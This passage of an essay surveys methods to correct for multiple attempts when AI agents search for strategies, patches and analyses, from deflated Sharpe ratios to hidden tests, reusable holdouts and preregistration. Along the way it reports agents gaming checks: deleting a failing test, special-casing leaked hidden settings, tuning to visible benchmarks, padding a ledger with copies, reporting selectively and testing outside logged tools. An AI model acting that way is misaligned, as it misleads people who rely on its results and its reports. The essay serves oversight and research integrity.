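The correction starts by estimating how well the best strategy would do if none of them had any skill:

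SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

*N* is the number of strategies tried and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. The expression in square brackets is roughly how many standard deviations above average the luckiest of *N* strategies will be. It is about 2.5 for 100 strategies and 3.9 for 10,000.

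The second step compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, with that threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* × SR + (*k* − 1) × SR² / 4)]

*T* is the number of periods with a recorded return, such as trading days, and both ratios are for one period. The skewness *s* describes how lopsided the returns are, and the kurtosis *k* describes how often extreme ones occur. Despite its name, the deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability-like score between 0 and 1, and analysts commonly require at least 0.95.

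One of Gençay's searches illustrates the correction. An agent based on GPT-4.1 proposed a hundred strategies for trading American shares, using prices from 2017 to 2021, and the ledger recorded 102 trials in total. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding all the shares. The threshold, based on how well the best of 102 strategies could do by luck, was 1.21. The strategy beat it by 0.48, which over five years is about 0.48 × √5, or 1.07 standard errors. This gives a probability of Φ(1.07) = 0.86, below the required 0.95.

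If the agent had planned this strategy in advance and tested no others, the threshold would have been zero and the score would have exceeded 0.999. Adjusting for the other 101 trials lowered the score enough that a cautious investor would decline the strategy. When Gençay ran it on prices from 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it earned 4.7% over the four years, while buying and holding earned 40.8%.

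The formula depends on how widely the discarded results varied as well as how many there were. *Machine Learning*, a page from the investment firm AQR, therefore describes disclosure of the discarded results as the key to the problem. If a report gives only "best of 102" and omits the other scores, the reader can't calculate the threshold.

The exact number of trials matters less as it grows. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applied the correction to its own record of 545 trials and later to all 1,620. With the same data, tripling the number of trials raises the threshold by only about 10%. The length of the test period matters more. With 139 days of data, the threshold for 545 trials was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 per year, which hardly any real strategy achieves.

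The shorter the record, therefore, the fewer strategies can be tried before one is likely to look good by chance. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues cite a limit of 45 variations of a strategy for five years of daily data. By the formula above, the best of 45 strategies with no skill has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1, which many investors would consider good.

Adjusting for the number of attempts cannot detect cheating. Gençay deliberately built a trading strategy that used the next day's returns, which no trader could know. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, its deflated score was the maximum of 1.00, and it did even better on the later prices. Similarly, a coding agent that deletes a failing test may pass on its first attempt, and only the entry for changes to the check reveals the deletion.

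### When attempts are near copies

The formula for the threshold assumes that the *N* strategies are independent, but agents tend to repeat themselves. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), agents again ran searches of about a hundred strategies. With GPT-4.1, roughly two thirds of the strategies in most searches had returns almost identical to those of an earlier strategy (a correlation of at least 0.95). With Claude Sonnet 5, more than 40% did.

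One way to account for this is to calculate an effective number of trials from the average correlation between them, ρ:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

An average correlation of just 0.1 reduces 100 trials to about 9. By this formula, the full-length searches were equivalent to roughly 14 to 32 independent strategies. Gençay's headline estimate is lower, at 6 to 8. Another approach is to group similar strategies and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to 9 this way. Its strategy failed even with this lower count, with a deflated score of 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials separately would have more than doubled the threshold if the results had varied by the same amount.

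Whether a strategy passes can depend on how many independent trials the researcher counts. Suppose the 102 trials behind the Sharpe ratio of 1.69 counted as only seven independent trials, with the same variance. The threshold would fall from 1.21 to about 0.66, and the deflated score would rise from 0.86 to about 0.99. The strategy would then pass, even though it did badly on the later prices. The choice of how to group trials is therefore another researcher degree of freedom, which a researcher can use to get the verdict they want.

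Near copies cause a further problem if the agent has to pass the threshold during its search. In this study, the software recalculated the threshold after every trial, and in most searches the agent could endorse a strategy only if it passed. An agent could lower the threshold by submitting copies of a mediocre strategy, because average scores reduce the variation in the recorded scores, which lowers the threshold more than the higher count raises it. For example, if an agent has tested 50 strategies and adds 50 more that all score exactly the average, the count doubles but the threshold falls by about 22%.

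Gençay used two defences: a minimum value for the variance and a rule that the threshold may never fall. The live threshold also used the full count of attempts, because an effective count would have dropped as copies were added, making the trick easier.

Without the correction, the system recommended a strategy in all 16 searches. With it, the system reported in 36 of 37 searches that it had found nothing it could certify. Gençay could not distinguish any selected strategy's returns on later prices from luck, including those of the one that passed. This doesn't prove that the rejected strategies were all worthless, because the main test used only four years of later prices. Gençay's earlier paper calculates that it takes about eleven years to distinguish a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from luck.

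A programmer can spot the simplest duplicates in code by inspection. If two patches differ only in a comment, they behave identically, so testing the second just repeats the first test. Attempts are harder to count when an agent keeps the same repair and tries ten values of a rounding constant. A correlation formula might give an effective count of only one or two because the programs are so similar. But each value gave the repair another chance to pass, even if the repair was based on a wrong diagnosis. The record should therefore keep all ten runs and describe what changed, so that the reader can see they were ten adjustments to one idea. The effective count is most useful as a lower limit on the number of attempts, with the full count as the upper limit.

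### Comparing a result with its alternatives

A count covers the analyses that an agent ran, whereas Gelman and Loken were also concerned about those it would have run. Miao and colleagues address this with the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses of the same data would have produced. If *t* is the reported result, then

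*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of *t* or lower) and (share with a result of *t* or higher)

The p-value measures uncertainty from variation in the data under a fixed analysis, while the m-value measures uncertainty from the choice of analysis on a fixed dataset. A result can be extreme by one measure and ordinary by the other.

Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the shares from a large sample. In their method, Agentic Bootstrap, agents generate the analyses and software logs each one. For the immigration question, the sample was the 4,392 models that had passed review. They came from 60 runs, 20 with each of the two opposing personas and 20 without a stated opinion. The runs cost about $100 in total, and the same sample can be compared with any number of published results on that question.

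They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses that 42 human teams had reported. One analysis found that immigration strongly reduces support for welfare, with an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero. Its p-value is practically zero, but its m-value is 0.03, because only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result that low.

Of the human analyses, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05 and 1.8% had m-values below 0.01. If they had been random draws from the agents' collection, 5% would have been below 0.05. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40% of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the collection, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own.

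Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. That is plausible, but the teams may instead have preferred different methods from the agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. Each team reported 21 analyses on average, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess.

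The m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison. Suppose 10% of the analyses that measure recent migration reach a certain high result, and none of those that measure the existing immigrant population do. If a fifth of the collection measures recent migration, 2% of all analyses reach that result and its m-value is 0.04. If three fifths do, the same result has an m-value of 0.12 and no longer looks extreme.

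Miao and colleagues instructed their agents to vary seven kinds of choice and gave most of them strong opinions, which probably made the collection of analyses broader than ordinary researchers would have produced. They accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set of analyses. When they rebuilt the collection with a different company's agent, the rankings were similar and 93% of the decisions about which human analyses were extreme stayed the same, so the choice of agent mattered little here. They did not report a similar check with different personas.

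The 4,392 analyses also include near copies, because each agent built on its own earlier models. An m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of about 0.005 if all the analyses were independent, but about 0.04 if the models within each of the 60 runs were so alike that each run counted as one analysis. Miao and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole runs.

A result with a low m-value may still be correct, since the best analysis of a dataset may be one that few people would think of. A typical result can also be wrong if most of the analyses share a mistake. So the m-value is a reason to look at how the author chose the analysis, but a weak basis for deciding which result to believe.

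Even with these limits, rerunning an agent lets researchers see which paths an analysis might have taken, which they could rarely do before. With human analysts, they had to recruit dozens of teams, and even then they usually saw only what each team chose to report. When an agent repeats a task, software can log everything it tries. But the reruns need to use the same model, instructions and tools as the original work, because a newer model, for example, might take different paths.

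### How much a log helps an auditor

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much a record improves the detection of selective reporting. They collected 200 projects by the automated research systems described earlier, which had reported results selectively in half of the projects. An AI auditor, based on a Gemini model from 2025, judged the projects from the papers alone and from the papers with the logs and code.

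| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Selective projects that the auditor caught | 32% | 67% |
| Sound projects that it wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 53.5% | 70% |

The papers alone were almost useless for identifying selective projects, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With the logs and code, the auditor could compare the reported findings with everything the system had tried, and it caught twice as many of the selective projects with hardly any more false alarms.

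An accuracy of 70% is still too low for the auditor to decide cases alone. Half of the projects in this test were selective, and in most real collections the share would presumably be lower. If it were 10%, then in every 1,000 projects the auditor would catch 67 of the 100 selective ones and wrongly flag 243 of the 900 sound ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Newer models would probably do better, but a journal using such an auditor would need people to check what it flags.

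Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit the logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own. Their results support this but don't show how much of the improvement came from the logs and how much from the code.

### What logs cost and what they miss

Recording attempts adds little to the cost of a search. In Gençay's system, each trial adds one row to the ledger, while searching a hundred strategies costs about $1.80 with GPT-4.1 or $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5 and takes between 28 and 80 minutes. The record can also save money. When the software was set to stop after three trials in a row with the threshold at or above the best score, it reached the same verdict after 8 or 9 trials, at about a twelfth of the cost.

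Reading the record is time-consuming by comparison. A typical coding session contains dozens of actions, most of which have no bearing on whether the final patch is right. A programmer who receives ten such sessions a day won't read them all. The software can help by producing a short table of attempts, with one line for each run of a check, and keeping the full output for anyone who wants to investigate a particular line. Companies may also hesitate to share complete logs, which can contain passwords or customers' data.

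The greater weakness is that a log misses any attempt made outside the system that keeps it. Gençay's ledger is complete because the agent can't test a strategy without the test being recorded. A coding agent usually has a command line, so it can copy a function into a temporary file and try it there, and a tool that records only official test runs will miss that attempt. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may not detect misconduct that never appears in the logs.

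The count can also leave out attempts made in other sessions. Gençay repeated one search five times, and each run calculated its threshold from its own 18 trials. That is correct for judging each run separately, and Gençay reported all five. But if someone had published only the best run, the relevant count would have been 90, and the threshold should have been about a third higher. The log of that run would have been accurate and complete, but it would not have included the other 72 trials.

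A software project can miss fewer attempts by counting them on the server that runs its tests instead of in each agent's session. The server can then number every patch submitted for a bug, whichever agent or person submitted it. It still won't count tests that someone runs on a private copy of the code, or the times an analyst looked at the data before the logging began.

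## Fixing the plan in advance and checking on unseen cases

Some remedies work even if the log is incomplete and nobody knows how many attempts the agent made. The simplest is to hold some tests back until the agent has finished, then run them once.

### One check on a finished patch

Suppose the programmer with the faulty date parser draws 50 dates at random from the company's records and hides them from the agent. A patch that misreads 10% of the dates in those records will pass all 50 tests with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This probability is the same whether the patch is the agent's first attempt or its eleventh, because the agent finished the patch before the hidden dates could influence it.

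The same approach works for data analysis. An agent can try a hundred models on half of a dataset, choose one, and run it once on the other half. If there is no real effect, the chance of a significant result returns to 5%. However, testing on half the data makes it easier to miss a real effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect using all the data has only about a 51% chance using half.

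Earlier failures suggest that a task is hard, and they still matter after a patch passes a hidden check. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, a patch that passed on the eleventh attempt was right 17% of the time. If hidden tests then catch 95% of the remaining wrong patches and pass every right one, a patch that passes both checks is right 80% of the time. For a patch that passed on the first attempt, the figure rises from 78% to 99%.

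Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran a final check of this kind on programs for graphics chips. Three leading models tried to speed up existing programs over 10 to 15 rounds. Software kept a new version only if it scored better on a few visible settings, such as particular input sizes. After the last round, Gallego ran each surviving program on one hidden setting. Of 53 programs that had gained at least 5% on the visible settings, 16 gained less than 5% or gave wrong answers on the hidden one.

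In nine of the 16 failures, the model had tuned the program for the visible settings and neglected the others. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the visible settings but 10% slower on the hidden one. Two other failures were not the model's fault, because the original program already ran about as fast as the hardware allowed on the hidden setting.

A hidden test doesn't work if the agent can guess it. Three of the task descriptions accidentally included the hidden setting, and models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed it from the descriptions and repeated the searches, that code disappeared, and one program's speed in the hidden setting fell from 2.3 times the original to 0.7 times. Models can also guess standard values without being told, so in the leap-year example, a hidden test for 3600 would be safer than one for 2400.

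The hidden test must also measure what the agent claims. All nine programs tuned to visible settings still gave correct answers on the hidden setting, but eight ran slower there than the original program. A test of correctness alone would have missed the slowdown.

Holding tests back is hard for small projects because they have few to spare. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that improves AI agents and hides part of each test suite from the agents. On its largest suite, one round of changes raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. The paper presents this match as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two extra passes. The other hidden sets contained four to eight cases, and the system hides nothing when a suite has fewer than 20. Measuring a pass rate near 50% to within five points takes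 about 385 randomly chosen cases.

If there are no tests to spare, somebody can write new ones from the bug report without looking at the patch. A tester who has read the patch may think only of the cases it handles. If the report is unclear, though, the tester and the agent can still misread it in the same way. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, separate systems wrote the patches and the tests, and 22% of the patches that passed at first were still wrong. Writing new tests also takes time, and a good patch can fail a mistaken test.

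Neither kind of hidden test reveals unreported runs. If a programmer runs the final check on five finished patches and forwards only the one that passes, the check becomes another round of selection.

### How hidden tests wear out

Suppose the hidden tests fail and the programmer tells the agent only that they failed. The agent revises its patch, and the programmer runs the same tests again. After ten pass-or-fail results, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, and the agent could write a different program in response to each. The hidden test set has to be large enough that none of those programs is likely to score well by luck.

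Gallego gives a formula for the worst case. A single check with no feedback needs about 150 random cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a score is at most ten points too high. After the agent has received ten yes-or-no answers, the check needs about 530 cases. If the agent instead sees exact measurements on three settings in each of ten rounds, the number rises to about 67,000. These numbers allow for an agent that uses all the information it receives, although an agent may use little of it.

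The programmer could use a new hidden set after every answer, but that is often impractical. In 2015, two groups of computer scientists proposed ways to reuse one set by revealing less about it.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the hidden data, or holdout, only through software. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, the software follows these steps:

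1. It calculates the answer on both the training data and the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the analyst has overfitted. The software returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
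5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single case, so the analyst can't gradually reconstruct the holdout from the answers. The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

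Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 random variables. An analyst kept variables that seemed to predict a coin flip in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one model. Reusing an ordinary holdout gave an estimated accuracy of over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout gave an estimate close to 50%. In a second test, 20 variables were weakly related to the outcome, and the analyst could still find a good model using Thresholdout.

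That experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, it would take about 14 million holdout cases to guarantee 100 answers to within ten points, with a budget of ten overfits. Using a fresh set for every question would take only about 41,500 cases in total. The formal guarantee is therefore of little use for a software project with a few hundred tests, although the method may work well in practice with far less data.

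### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, addressed a narrower problem. In machine-learning competitions, entrants submit predictions many times and see their scores on hidden data. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a series of submissions might look like this:

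| Submission | Accuracy on the hidden data | Score the entrant sees |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80.2% | 80% |
| Second | 80.7% | 80% |
| Third | 78.9% | 80% |
| Fourth | 81.4% | 81% |

The entrant can't tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first, or that the third was worse. Because the displayed score can rise only a limited number of times, far fewer sequences of scores are possible than with exact scores. The Ladder guarantees only that the displayed score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, which is enough for a leaderboard. Halving the worst-case error takes roughly eight times as much hidden data, but even a large increase in submissions raises that error only slightly.

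The competition site Kaggle instead rounded scores to five decimal places and limited how often entrants could submit. Blum and Hardt attacked both systems with a version of the majority vote of random answer sheets described earlier. Kaggle's scores quickly became too favourable, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true scores. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition, and the Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder didn't distort the results.

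An entrant with several accounts can start a new ladder with each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five agents working separately on one problem create the same difficulty if each has its own ladder and they share what they learn.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, adapted the Ladder for Claude agents that developed machine-learning models. Their version returned a single bit indicating whether the agent's latest model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores.

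They also fixed a budget of 50 submissions and 7 improvements in advance. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so at most about 14 million histories can lead to a seventh improvement. With 5,000 hidden cases, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A more precise calculation for classification tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the number of improvements.

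The agents that saw exact scores barely overfitted either, so the experiment shows that the Ladder didn't reduce performance, but not that it prevented overfitting. To produce overfitting, Bertran, Roth and Wu had to give agents the validation data and tell them to maximize their scores by any means. They then tested whether a fresh agent without that data could match each result from a description of at most 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words). It failed on all 38 results that were clearly overfitted and on 6 of the other 64. A short description can often hold a method that works, but it can't hold memorized answers. The check requires training every model again, and it can't reveal how many models the first agent tried.

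### A limit on retries

The budget of 50 submissions is a retry limit. If software enforces such a limit and the final report states it, the reader knows the maximum number of attempts without relying on the agent's count. For example, if a data analysis is limited to five tests, the reader can apply a significance threshold of 0.01 even if the agent reports only one test.

In the example of the 1,000 tasks, stopping after three attempts leaves 612 passing patches, of which 439 (72%) are right. Without a limit, 54% of passing patches are right. The limit excludes 100 right patches and 288 wrong ones.

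A limit on patches doesn't restrict reruns. An agent allowed three patches and unlimited runs of a flaky test can still get a lucky pass on the first patch. The limit also has to cover every agent that works on the task, or a programmer can get around it by starting another agent.

Some retries are harmless, so a rule can also specify what justifies a retry. For an experiment in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used language models to label texts. If an answer had the wrong format, they allowed one rerun with the same prompt and settings. If the second answer was also unusable, they dropped that text. They never reran valid answers that they disliked.

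### Registering the plan first

Researchers can fix many other choices through preregistration, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists adopted the practice more recently. Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, because nobody can fit the plan to them.

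Registering a plan in advance offers less protection when an AI agent does the analysis, because a researcher can run the agent privately first. Miao and colleagues' agents could fit a hundred models in about 15 minutes. A researcher could choose the best of them, register it as the plan, and run it again. The published analysis would then match the registered one, even though the researcher had chosen it after seeing the results.

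*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies in which AI agents replace human participants. Researchers would register the exact model version, full prompts, settings, statistical tests, rules for excluding answers, and retry limits. Without a registered limit on retries, a researcher could repeat a question whenever a model refused to answer, keep the replies that fitted the hypothesis, and describe the retries as routine error handling.

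To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from below zero to above 1, on a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could therefore choose a defensible specification and report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or an effect in the opposite direction.

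Some economists have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because a hidden search is easier. That is true, but it is also easier to search before registering, so the template asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. This helps honest researchers, but it depends on self-reporting, which agents often get wrong. Preregistration also takes planning time, and researchers may later realize that the registered analysis was a poor choice. They can still change it if they disclose and justify the change.

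### Committing before the next model exists

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make the private search less useful in research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of texts. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When a company releases the first eligible model, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it. Nobody outside that company could have tried the procedure on the model beforehand.

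The test used two questions with known answers. In the first, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The correct share was presumably zero, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the second, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the second day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

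Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or, for the diaries, chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. On the next model, 17 of the 23 review hacks (74%) and 32 of the 44 diary hacks (73%) failed. They registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

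A result can cross such low thresholds by accident, so these percentages need a baseline. For the diaries, about 24% of all usable results crossed the 53% line. Among combinations that had already worked as hacks, 27% crossed it on the next model, so searching for a hack gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is the method's purpose. But a false positive rate of 24% is still high, so a registered study also needs a stricter threshold. For the reviews, 26% of the hacks carried over, about twice the overall rate of 12%, so searching still gave some advantage.

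The method did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it about as often as the same model did on a repeat. The main drawback is the wait, which had a median of about ten days for the models in the study. Waiting without registering wouldn't be enough, because four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations.

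A researcher could privately register many plans and publish only the one that works. Some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public, which makes this harder. The method also replaces only the model, while the texts stay the same. If the diaries in a sample happen to show fewer calories on the second day, every accurate model will find that pattern. Similarly, if an agent tries many regressions on a fixed dataset and picks one, a newer model that runs the same regression will get the same answer.

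### Asking agents to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should use their cheap labour to try to refute claims. Good tests eliminate wrong versions of a program, but in data analysis each new model can add another plausible explanation. They therefore propose a "falsification-first standard", under which a finding isn't complete until it comes with the best available attempt to disprove it.

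Their demonstration used an American health survey from 2017 and 2018. They asked one agent for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another for evidence of no association. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower on a 27-point scale for every 10 additional units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

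The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. On the same scale, the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small effect the first agent reported. A critic would do better to ask whether such a small effect matters and whether it still appears under other reasonable analysis choices.

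If the first result didn't fit the hypothesis, the instructions also let each agent try only one more defensible specification and required it to report both. This limit couldn't prevent opposite conclusions, because the instructions had already steered the agents towards different samples, weights and control variables.

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that could show a hypothesis to be false. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. Multiplying e-values from a properly designed sequence gives a running product with at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 by luck. This lets the agent decide after each test whether to continue, without inflating the false positive rate. This guarantee fails if the agent leaves out unfavourable tests.

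Attempts at refutation can be reported selectively too. An author's agent might run twenty and report only the three that the claim survived. Fa and Culjak suggest that publishers require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to attack it with their own agents. A reviewer's agent doesn't need to know what the author's agent tried, but its number of attempts must also be limited, because a critic who can search without limit can "refute" almost anything. If a real effect has an 80% chance of showing up in any one study, at least one of twenty independent studies will miss it 99% of the time.

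Even a fair critic can only reanalyse the data it has. POPPER works on existing databases and sometimes accepts a false hypothesis because the data contain a misleading association. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments to distinguish between competing explanations, and they would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis until such an experiment confirms it.
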